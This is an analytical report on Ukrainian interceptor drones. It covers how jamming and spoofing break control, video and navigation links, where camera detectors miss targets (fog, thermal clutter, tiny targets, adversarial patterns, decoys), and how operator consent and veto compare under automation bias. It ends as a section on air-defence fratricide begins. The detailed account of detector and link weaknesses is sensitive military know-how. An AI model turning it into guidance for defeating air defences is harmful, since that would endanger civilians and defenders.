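Electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or detect an opponent's systems, causes most of Ukraine's interceptor losses, according to Defence24. Developers have responded with radios that use several frequencies, navigation that works without satellites, and software that continues the attack after the link fails. These remedies address different problems, because an interceptor depends on commands from the crew, video sent back to them, a position, a radar track and its own view of the target, and any of these can fail while the others still work.

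### What each link does

If the control link carrying the crew's commands fails during a fully piloted engagement, the attack is over because nobody is steering the drone. Onboard software can keep the drone stable, fly it along a planned course and steer the last stretch once the camera detects the target, but it can't replace the crew's decision to attack or break off.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a weak jammer close to a receiver can drown out a strong transmitter far away. Russian manufacturers have begun to fit jammers to attack drones, Euromaidan Press reports. These jammers are most effective as the interceptor closes in, which is also when a person wants to confirm the target. Suppose, for illustration, that the jammer breaks the link at 500 metres. If the interceptor first sees its target at 800 metres, the link would last another 6.5 seconds in a tail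 chase closing at 165 km/h, or 1.7 seconds in a head-on approach closing at 650 km/h. With the camera assumed in the earlier calculations, a person can recognise the target only within 200 metres, so the crew would lose the link before they could confirm the target, however slowly the interceptor approached.

The video link, which carries the camera's pictures to the crew, can fail while the control link still works, so the pilot can send commands but can't see their effect. A delayed picture may be more dangerous than a blank screen, because the pilot may trust it. If the interceptor and target approach head-on at a combined 650 km/h, a picture half a second old shows the target 90 metres further away than it is. Onboard software avoids this delay by reading the camera directly, but a person who has to confirm the target still sees the delayed picture. A single still of the locked object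 needs much less data than video, so a weak link might still carry enough for that person to approve or reject the target.

Both armies have also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot can still see the video and call off the attack. But an interceptor flying at 350 km/h would have to unspool nearly 100 metres of fibre every second, which probably makes the method impractical for fast chases.

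Losing satellite navigation mainly harms the flight to the target area. Software can estimate the drone's position from its motion sensors, but the error grows quickly. An uncorrected acceleration measurement error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimate 90 metres off after one minute and 810 metres off after three. A camera with a 60-degree view covers about 460 metres on either side of its centre line at a distance of 800 metres, so after three minutes the target could be out of view. Ground beacons can limit the position error. Once the camera is tracking the target, the drone's position hardly matters for steering, because the software needs only the direction to the target.

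A commander may decide in advance that a drone can attack only within a certain area, but if spoofing gives the drone a false position, the drone can leave that area without detecting the error. Ukraine's own jamming of attack drones may cause similar trouble for nearby interceptors that use the same navigation satellites.

Crews use radar data to work out where to send the interceptor, and in a one-click engagement the operator may have no other information. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Russian attacks near the front force crews to move their radars often, and that radars with overlapping coverage then interfere with each other. Small reconnaissance drones can also disappear from the screen. In the 10 seconds after a radar measurement, a Geran-2 moves 514 metres and a jet drone at 500 km/h moves 1,389 metres. Software can extend the last known course in a straight line, but it can't predict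 a turn. A specialist at the Prytula Foundation wants to put many sensors on towers and tall buildings so that crews don't depend on radar alone.

Developers rely heavily on onboard cameras to counter jamming because the cameras need no radio link, but a camera only helps if the drone gets close enough to see its target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of their targets. He was describing attacks on ground targets, where drones face Russian jammers along the front line. An interceptor over Kyiv is further from those jammers, but it has the same limitation if its radio link fails early in the flight.

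### Losing the link and losing the veto

Autonomy helps most when the radio link fails, but nobody can then correct a false lock or call the drone off. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strike drones from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers. Its figures are for strikes on ground targets, so they don't predict how well interceptors would perform, but they do explain why a unit under heavy jamming would want the software.

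Suppose a person with a working link would catch 80 per cent of false locks, and jamming breaks the link in 40 per cent of engagements. If the drone continues without the link, the person catches only 48 per cent of false locks (0.6 × 0.8), and the other 52 per cent end in an attack on the wrong object. If the drone breaks off whenever it loses the link, only 12 per cent of false locks end in an attack, but the defenders also give up 40 per cent of their attacks on the right target.

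This calculation treats jamming and false locks as unrelated. Near the front they probably increase together, because jamming is heaviest where both sides fly the most drones. The person would then be missing from the engagements where a check is most useful.

A designer has four basic choices for what the drone does when the link fails:

| Response | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Jamming alone doesn't save the target | Nobody can stop an attack on the wrong object |
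| Circle and wait | A person may regain control | The target escapes: a drone at 500 km/h flies 4.2 km in 30 seconds |
| Return | The crew can use the aircraft again | The drone needs a reliable position and brings explosives back towards people |
| Destroy itself | No armed drone flies on without control | Debris falls on whatever is below, and jamming costs the defender an interceptor each time |

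A multicopter that loses contact with its operator rarely has enough battery to wait or return. If the charge normally needs the operator's command to explode, continuing the attack works only if software can detonate it instead or the impact alone is enough. A specialist told Ukrainska Pravda that pilots have sometimes rammed the target after a warhead failed to explode.

A sensible compromise is to let the drone continue after the link fails only if someone has already confirmed the target on camera, and otherwise have it break off. But this works only if the software stays on the object that the person approved. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A person could have correctly confirmed the vehicle as the target without preventing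 this mistake.

The software therefore needs a rule for what to do when it loses sight of the target. *Project SCOUT* (2026) describes a test interceptor that guards a boundary like a goalkeeper. It drops its track after half a second without a valid detection, and it sets its commanded speed to zero when its latest detection is out of date. A half-second limit would have ended the Valkenburg interceptor's pursuit of a false target much sooner, but it would also have made the interceptor drop the real target in the successful run with a 1.7-second gap. After dropping a track, SCOUT's software can start a new one. If the link is down when it does, no person has approved the new object.

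### What the camera fails to detect

Detection programs score highly on standard collections of drone videos, but their performance drops sharply when the weather, background or camera changes. On the standard videos, one program listed in *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, found 96 per cent of the drones in its test, and two others found 92 per cent in a different test.

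#### Fog, rain and snow

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added artificial fog at ten strengths to clear-weather videos of drones. The drones and their positions stayed the same, so only visibility changed. They tested one program trained on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how well each program found drones, avoided false alarms and marked the drones' positions.

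| Fog | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Fifth of ten levels | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Heaviest | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Most of the decline occurred in the lighter fog. By the third-lightest level, the share of drones that the first program found had fallen from 92 per cent to 38 per cent. Training with fog greatly improved results at moderate levels but lowered the clear-weather score by about 9 per cent, and detection still failed in the thickest fog.

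The fog in this experiment was harsher than even fog would be, because it was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. With even fog, the first program's score fell from 0.492 at the lightest level to 0.114 at the heaviest. The fog levels also don't correspond to visibility in metres, so a commander can't use them to decide when to ground interceptors.

Fast interceptors may have as much trouble with blur as with fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues compare their results with earlier tests of the same kind of program by Munir and colleagues. Those tests used a more lenient score out of 100, which fell from 95.6 to 47.9 in torrential rain and to 21.9 under heavy motion blur.

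*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) tested several drone-detection programs on computer-generated city scenes showing the same drone flight in clear and bad weather. On average, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of detections that were false hardly changed. If the same holds in real weather, snow and fog mostly make interceptors miss targets and have little effect on how often they chase the wrong thing.

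The fog experiment does not necessarily contradict this. The false share of detections rose steadily there as the fog thickened, but that share can rise without any extra false alarms. If a program makes 90 correct detections and 3 false ones, its false share is 3 per cent. If fog then removes 52 of the correct detections and none of the false ones, the share rises to 7 per cent.

Bad weather can also help the defenders. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Russian reconnaissance drones usually fly at 2,000 to 5,000 metres, but that cloud sometimes forces them down to 1,000 to 1,500 metres, where they can be easier to hit.

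#### Night, clutter and small targets

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so they work at night. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested seven versions of a common detection program on a varied set of thermal videos, and all seven missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. The version that missed the fewest, 42 per cent, was wrong in 37 per cent of its detections. Another was wrong in only 3 per cent of its detections but missed 54 per cent of the drones. A manufacturer can therefore make either version look good by publishing only one of the two figures.

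The more cautious version missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 22 per cent against the sky, but 64 per cent in front of buildings and 68 per cent in urban areas. When a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent. These results suggest that flying low helps a Shahed in two ways, because trees hide it from radar and an interceptor looking down sees it against the ground. But a Shahed has a hot engine and is much larger than most drones in such videos, so an interceptor's actual miss rates may be lower.

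The program also missed more drones when they appeared smaller in the picture. It missed 71 per cent of those that covered an area smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, and 34 per cent of those between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32. Software can find more tiny targets by examining a large picture in overlapping pieces at full resolution. When the weather researchers tried this on real videos, misses among the smallest drones fell from 74 to 43 per cent. But the share of false detections rose from 24 to 43 per cent, and the time per picture rose from 12 to more than 50 milliseconds. In 50 milliseconds, two aircraft closing at 650 km/h get 9 metres closer.

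The miss rate per picture can't be used as the miss rate per engagement, because misses come in runs. The cloud or rooftop that hides the target in one picture is still there in the next. A program that misses 54 per cent of single pictures will therefore miss ten in a row more often than the roughly 0.2 per cent of the time expected if each picture were independent. False detections persist for the same reason. The thermal detector consistently labelled aircraft as drones, and in one picture it marked an aircraft while missing the real drone.

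#### Unfamiliar shapes, decoys and friendly aircraft

A detector trained on a fixed list of categories can fail on anything outside it. *DroneGround* (2026) left all gun-like payloads out of the training images and then tested two programs on those payloads. The program with a fixed list failed, while one that describes images in words could often still report a drone carrying something. That helps when an enemy changes its equipment, but knowing that a drone is carrying an object isn't enough to decide whether to attack it.

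Disguise is another source of error. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulated defence in which language models directed the interceptors and pictures of drones built from stuffed birds represented intruders. A cheaper model dismissed one intruder as a bird, while a more capable model identified it as artificial. *SimD3* (2026) uses the more common approach of adding birds to the training images as distractors. Both programs it tested still failed on drones that covered very few pixels, as a target does when the interceptor first sees it.

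Decoys cause a different problem. Software that locks onto a decoy may be working correctly, because the decoy is an enemy drone, but the crew loses an interceptor it could have used on a drone with a warhead.

Friendly drones are even harder to identify, because a camera shows an aircraft's shape but not who sent it. Ukrainian crews plan flights and avoid hitting their own drones using Mission Control, an application in the army's Delta system, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A Ukrainian specialist saw Russian drones with wings painted in different colours so that members of a group could recognise each other. Colour is hard to see at night or against a bright sky, and an opponent can copy it. A shared flight plan works in the dark, but only if every unit enters its flights and the interceptor's crew receives the updates.

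Adversarial patterns are surface designs that make a detector miss or misread an object that people can see clearly. The published work here concerns ground vehicles seen from above, so it gives no error rate for interceptors. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), patterns designed without practical limits were highly effective, but those that someone could realistically apply to a vehicle worked less well. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the effect also varies strongly between cameras. A person watching the video is a good safeguard against these errors, so they become more serious when the video link fails.

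### Why last season's results may not hold

Russia changes its drones in response to interceptors. Shaheds with rear-facing cameras swerve automatically, much as Russian reconnaissance drones already did. An interceptor that follows such a turn too sharply can stall. The turn sometimes saves a reconnaissance drone, but the drone usually abandons its mission afterwards, so even a miss can help the defenders. An attack drone, however, can resume its route, and a false alarm wastes little more than some fuel.

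Operators control some newer Shaheds remotely, using other drones to relay the signal, but Varshava, the interception commander, says most still follow a programmed route. Defence24 says interceptors succeed against jet drones in about 10 per cent of launches, or roughly 300 drones. Since 300 is a tenth of Russia's estimated monthly output of jet drones, the 10 per cent is probably the share of jet drones that interceptors stopped rather than the share of interceptors that hit.

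A program's average detection rate can fall when the mix of targets changes, even if the program stays the same. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of propeller drones and 60 per cent of jets. When jets make up 5 per cent of the targets, it detects 93 per cent overall. When they make up 60 per cent, roughly their share in late November, it detects 74 per cent.

The training footage can also become outdated. Software trained on tail chases of propeller drones has had few examples of jets or head-on approaches. Performance also varied by season at one site, where the weather researchers filmed from the same position in summer and winter. Their program missed 31 per cent of drones in summer and 21 per cent in winter. About 8 per cent of its detections were false in summer, compared with less than 1 per cent in winter.

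A new camera can lower accuracy, just as a new target can. The thermal researchers had recordings of the same flights from two cameras. A program trained on the first camera scored 0.459 on the second, compared with 0.690 for a program trained on the second. The program trained on the second camera lost almost no accuracy on the first. In one recording, an automatic contrast adjustment alone made the software lose a drone that was still visible. A manufacturer that switches to a cheaper camera because of a shortage may therefore lose accuracy it had already demonstrated.

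Ukrainian companies deal with these changes by training small programs on small data sets, so that they can update the programs quickly. CSIS reports that recognition software needs a constant supply of new battlefield images. Frequent updates are the right response to an enemy that adapts, but each update creates a new program, and the fog experiment shows that training a program for one condition can make it perform slightly worse in another.

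### How rare targets produce wrong locks

Even if interceptor software has a low false-alarm rate, about half of its lock-ons can be mistaken when hostile drones are rare. In an example with assumed figures, the software examines 1,000 objects over several days near the front, of which 20 are hostile drones and 980 are friendly drones, other aircraft or birds. It locks onto 95 per cent of the hostile drones and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the other objects, which gives 19 correct lock-ons and about 20 mistaken ones.

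correct locks = 20 × 0.95 = 19

wrong locks = 980 × 0.02 = 19.6

share of locks that are wrong = 19.6 ÷ (19 + 19.6) = 51 per cent

The same software does much better where most objects are hostile, as they might be in closed airspace during a raid:

| Hostile objects in 1,000 | Wrong locks at a 2% false-alarm rate | Wrong locks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 5% |
| 200 | 8% | 0.4% |
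| 500 | 2% | 0.1% |

A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent is not unusually bad. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. Its classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, with 1.1 per cent false positives and 0.7 per cent false negatives. These figures add up to 100, so the 1.1 per cent is apparently a share of all objects tested, and the error rate among objects that weren't birds would be higher. Including images of paragliders from a nearby airfield raised the error rate significantly.

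Published error rates for drone detectors usually come from videos in which a drone is nearly always present. One collection of thermal images has about 238,000 pictures and over 240,000 marked drones, an average of about one per picture. A detector that is wrong in 3 per cent of its detections on those images could be wrong far more often in a sky full of birds and friendly aircraft.

An independent check before the camera stage can greatly reduce the share of wrong locks. If radar and flight plans pass 90 per cent of the hostile objects and only 5 per cent of the others, the camera examines 18 hostile objects and 49 others, which gives 17.1 correct locks and about one wrong one. The share of locks that are wrong falls from 51 to 5 per cent, but the defenders miss about three of the 20 hostile drones instead of one. The check works only if it and the camera make different mistakes. A friendly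 fixed-wing drone with the speed and shape of a Russian one may pass both.

### What realistic tests would measure

A useful test would fly the interceptor among birds, friendly drones and ordinary aircraft, with no target present, and count false locks. Demonstrations rarely do this because their purpose is to hit a target. A developer would need about 3,000 separate encounters without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software locks onto fewer than one in 1,000 friendly objects. Recorded video could supply many of these encounters, provided that repeated images of the same bird aren't counted separately.

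Testers would also have to interrupt the control link, video link, satellite navigation and radar data, separately and together, at different points in the flight. For each case, they would record whether the drone did what its designers intended and how far it flew before doing it. Because a hit rate doesn't measure whether the veto works, they would also send orders to break off at different distances and count how many arrived in time for the aircraft to move clear.

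Weather tests need several levels of severity, because testing only in clear air and thick fog would not show where between them a program loses most of its ability. The tests should include target types, seasons and cameras that were absent from training. Testers should report misses and false locks at the same software setting, since a developer can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other.

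Testing each component separately isn't enough, because some faults appear only when the components run together. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a system that combines several sensors. In one test, three detectors received background noise and correctly reported no drone, but the combined threat score was 0.68. The program that merged their results had treated high confidence that there was no drone as high confidence that there was one.

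The enemy changes its drones within months, so Ukrainian manufacturers can't repeat a full programme of test flights after every software update. They could keep a library of recorded chases, including misses and chases involving birds or friendly aircraft, and run each new version on it before release. They could then use their limited test flights to test radio failures and late orders to break off the chase, which recorded video can't reproduce.

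## How well people supervise fast automation

Researchers who study operators use the term "management by consent" for operator-confirmed engagement and "management by exception" for supervised autonomy, where the person steps in only to veto an attack. Both can use the same software, screen and operator.

The difference between consent and veto hardly matters when the operator has time to examine every target. But if ten locks arrive and the operator can examine only six, a consent system leaves four drones unattacked, most of them probably hostile, while a veto system attacks four objects that nobody has looked at. An overloaded operator has much the same effect as the broken radio link in the earlier jamming example.

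Neither consent nor veto is safer in every case. If the operator doesn't examine an object, requiring consent could leave a Shahed flying above a city, while relying on a veto could let the interceptor hit a friendly aircraft. Consent also protects people only if the operator judges each target, because approving out of habit delays the interception without checking the target.

### Consent and veto with four drones

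Ruff and colleagues ran two experiments comparing consent, veto and manual control among people supervising up to four simulated drones. Consent gave the best performance and awareness of the situation in the first experiment, but that advantage disappeared in the second. Cummings and Mitchell point out in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that neither experiment separated the automation of flying, navigation and the mission itself, so it is hard to tell which one affected the results.

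Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones that attacked ground targets on a tight schedule. They kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the automated help with the mission. The participants, who included students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel, had drone, military or piloting experience and received 90 to 120 minutes of training. Each then completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

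The display had four versions, with three people assigned to each. In three versions, the person armed and fired every weapon. In the fourth, the software did both unless the person vetoed the action during a warning of up to 30 seconds, which is far longer than an interceptor's camera allows.

During the sessions, commanders cancelled some targets and announced the cancellations in a chat window. The twelve participants destroyed a total of one cancelled target in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rate rose from about 4 to 19 per cent.

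The veto group destroyed more wrong targets than the groups with the two middle versions. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), adds that veto produced the best results on several measures, but that drones also destroyed friendly targets more often.

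The evidence for automation bias is weak. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and the people with the simplest display also hit more wrong targets than the two middle groups. Automation bias can't explain their mistakes, because they fired every weapon themselves. A likelier cause is that the cancellation appeared in one window and the firing controls in another. A confirmation button on an interceptor would have the same problem if news of a friendly flight arrived on a different screen.

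In the busy session, people scored worst with a version meant to reduce their workload. Its software predicted busy periods, highlighted them and suggested postponing targets. Under pressure, people treated predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead as no less certain than those for the next five, and their requests for postponements created still more work. Cummings and Mitchell's contrast between this result and Ruff's good results for consent is a loose one, because their software gave advice about the schedule and people fired the weapons themselves, as they did with the two simpler displays.

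### What happens when one person has too many

One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling, missed six targets and sent a drone through a dangerous area. Two cases are too few to show which method is better, but the second shows that an operator can miss a problem for minutes on a screen he is supposed to be watching.

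Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones waited for human attention. Most of the delay occurred because the operator had lost track of the situation. Much less came from several drones needing help at once. A veto system does little to reduce the first kind of delay. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) added the waiting times to a computer model of how many drones one person can supervise. The predicted number fell by up to 67 per cent, and by 36 per cent even with a highly automated veto system. With that system, a person predicted to supervise ten drones before the waiting times were added would manage about six.

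Cummings describes a simulator in which one controller monitors Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirects them as the battle changes. In an experiment with simulated missiles of this kind, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 at a time while doing other tasks. Although the missiles flew themselves, the participants' performance and awareness of the situation fell markedly when they had 16 to supervise. The results also suggested that performance drops sharply once a person is busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

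At that threshold, one person can approve fewer targets than estimated earlier. Someone who needs 10 seconds per target and has 32 seconds could approve three by working without a pause, but only two by working 70 per cent of the time. A raid by 15 fast jet drones would then need eight people to approve targets instead of five. However, the Navy result comes from longer tasks, and crews may be able to work without a pause for half a minute.

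People can slow automation down, but they can also help. In another simulation, human guidance improved performance by up to 50 per cent in a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and attacked targets. The guidance made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. This fits the division of labour described earlier, in which software steers and a person chooses the target.

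### Identifying aircraft in seven to ten seconds

According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on the machine's bad advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, even though a human formally remains in charge.

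The largest experiment on a task close to air defence examined the effects of bad advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants learned to compare features such as the wing tips and tail, practised on five aircraft with feedback, and then judged ten more. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft.

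After most answers, a supposed team member offered advice, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the cases with advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those with a perfect practice score did so 18 per cent of the time.

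Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. So while the survey is good evidence about who will take an AI's advice, it is weaker evidence about who relies on that advice too much.

#### The West Point cadets

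For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets receive military training and some teaching about AI, but they are not air defence operators.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
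|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier AI trials in which people switched to wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% (range 4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (range 15.0–21.3%) |
| Easier AI trials recorded as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a safeguard, because the second row's percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with an AI adviser, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this error. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five.

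The last row probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. If about half the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers recorded a rejection in 229 of those. If all of these were real rejections, cadets ended up with the wrong answer nearly nine times in ten when the AI was right, although they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft without help. The count most likely includes trials in which the cadet already had the correct answer and so had no reason to switch.

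The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record than comparable members of the public did. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The comparable members of the public responded neither to the amount of testing nor to the type of adviser.

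Military training may well have helped the cadets. The gap between them and the public remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. But the two surveys took place three years apart, the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part, and they all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

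Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average. A person assisted by AI therefore does not necessarily perform better than a person alone, and interceptor manufacturers would have to measure whether their operators do.

### Why rare mistakes are the hardest to catch

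In the aircraft experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. Good interceptor software would be wrong far less often, which would give the operator fewer reasons to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen several hundred correct locks may therefore accept a wrong one more readily than the cadets did.

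Combat experience would do little to correct this. Ukraine's interceptor crews, which number more than a thousand, made about 3,500 hits in May, an average of three or four per crew. At that rate, if one engagement in a thousand involved a false lock, the average crew would encounter one about every 24 years. Some crews are much busier, but most would never learn from their own work what a false lock looks like.

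Long experience may make some errors more likely. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. The West Point experiment couldn't detect this kind of error, such as a cadet missing a friendly aircraft that the software had failed to flag, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

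#### Taking over in the middle

Before deciding what to do, a supervisor who takes control has to find the right video among several, recognise what the software is following, and judge whether there is still time to stop it. Someone who has been flying the interceptor already knows most of this.

If understanding the situation takes 5 seconds, a person who turns their attention to a tail chase 17 seconds before impact has 12 seconds left to decide. In a head-on approach with 4.4 seconds from first sight to impact, the interceptor hits before the person understands the situation. The 5 seconds are an assumption, and a well-designed display might shorten them. But realising that a drone needs attention can take much longer than any of these later steps, as with the circling drone that went unnoticed for nearly five minutes.

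Automatic steering removes the pilot's steering delay of about a fifth of a second but leaves the pilot less involved in the chase. Cummings and Mitchell cite work by Wickens and colleagues in which automating flight control reduced operators' workload and freed their attention for other tasks. The number of drones a commander assigns to an interceptor operator largely determines whether the operator uses that attention to check the target or to start another engagement.

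#### A box around the target

When software draws a green square around a speck, it also suggests what the speck is. The operator then only has to decide whether there is a good reason to disagree, rather than identify the object unaided, and a blurred image may not provide such a reason. At Valkenburg, both the software and the people watching its video mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target, although the square was probably not the only reason.

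The aircraft experiments avoided this problem by asking participants for a judgement before showing them the software's advice. The advice therefore couldn't influence their first look, and they had their own answer to defend. An interceptor operator usually sees the software's lock before judging the target, so the experiments may underestimate error rates in interception, even before allowing for the shorter time to decide.

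### Remedies and their cost in seconds

Training burdens crews least during an engagement, because they complete it beforehand. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they can't show which part of their education helped, or whether more of it would help further. Training would have to include false locks, since crews will rarely see them otherwise. A simulator could lock onto a bird or a friendly drone every few dozen chases, often enough for operators to keep looking for false locks.

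Information about reliability can also change decisions quickly. The cadets responded to a single phrase about how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. A display could similarly warn the crew before launch that the software performs poorly in fog or against rooftops. Confidence figures that change during the final approach would be harder to use. The failed scheduling display showed no measure of uncertainty. Cummings and Mitchell partly blame this for the poor decisions, but they didn't test a version that showed one.

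Reading a longer explanation is a poor use of an operator's last few seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust.

An independent check could work as it did in the aircraft experiments, with the operator identifying the object before the software shows its answer. Participants had 7 to 10 seconds to do this. In a tail chase closing at 165 km/h, the gap shrinks by 321 metres in 7 seconds and 458 metres in 10. The camera assumed earlier shows a recognisable target only within 200 metres, so the check would need a better lens or a slower approach. A head-on approach wouldn't leave enough time for it. Trained operators may need much less than 7 seconds, since that figure is a time limit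 rather than a measured reaction time. Horowitz and Kahn also didn't compare people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, so it is plausible that answering first helps, but their experiments didn't test it.

Stopping an attack should take no more effort than allowing it. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. For the same reason, a cancel command that requires two menus would be a poor choice for an interceptor, although the people in the experiment were not making life-or-death decisions in seconds. A large button adds no delay, but it may cause more accidental cancellations.

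Sound can alert a supervisor to a change without requiring another look at the screen. In earlier research on drone supervision, continuous sounds helped people monitor gradual changes, such as a drone drifting off its planned course. But other noise can mask an alarm, and interceptor crews work near engines, radios and explosions.

Of the possible remedies, giving each person fewer targets has the best support from the workload experiments. It adds no delay to any single decision, but it requires more operators. Defenders can instead keep the same crews and let some targets wait. Under consent, where an operator must approve each attack, this lets more drones through. Under veto, where the system attacks unless an operator stops it, the waiting targets are attacked anyway, so lowering the workload on paper doesn't improve supervision.

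### What a test of interceptor crews would need

None of the experiments described here tested interceptor crews. The closest, at West Point, used still pictures and cadets with no experience doing the job. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied how the kinds of error an automated aid makes affect trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. Ukraine's armed forces may have run their own tests and kept the results secret, for the same reasons that they don't publish miss rates.

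Simulators can't reproduce real danger, which might make operators more careful about friendly aircraft or more willing to fire at anything that could be a Shahed. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. The Patriot crews of 2003, discussed in the next section, faced real danger.

A useful experiment would randomly assign serving crews to consent or veto. They would watch recorded chases on their normal equipment, with the true time limits and realistic video delays. Most locks would be correct, but some would be on birds or friendly drones. Half the participants in each group would see the software's box from the start, and the others would judge the object before seeing the box. The researchers would count attacks on wrong objects, hostile drones that escaped, and orders to break off that came too late for the interceptor to move clear.

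The main practical difficulty in an experiment comparing consent with veto is the number of chases it would need. Suppose operators accepted 8.3 per cent of false locks under one rule and 18.2 per cent under the other, the same difference as between the cadets and the public. Each group would need to see about 180 false locks for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one lock in 100 were false, each group would have to watch 18,000 chases. At 20 seconds each, that is 100 hours per group, or two hours for each of 50 operators.

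A two-hour session is reasonable and long enough to show whether attention fades. The true number would be somewhat higher, because several mistakes by one careless operator are weaker evidence than the same number spread across several operators. If only one lock in 1,000 were false, every operator would need 20 hours of testing. Researchers would probably have to make false locks more common than they are in combat, so the results would underestimate how easily a crew that has never seen a false lock would accept one.

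## What accidents in fast air defence show

Several times, air defence crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft after judging a radar track in a few minutes or less. None of these cases involved an interceptor drone, but the official inquiries into them are the best record of what trained people do when a machine indicates a threat and they believe they are under attack.

IFF, short for "identification friend or foe", was central to several of the cases. A ground station or ship sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its equipment is broken, switched off or set to another code, so a missing reply doesn't show that an aircraft is hostile.

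### The Tornado, March 2003

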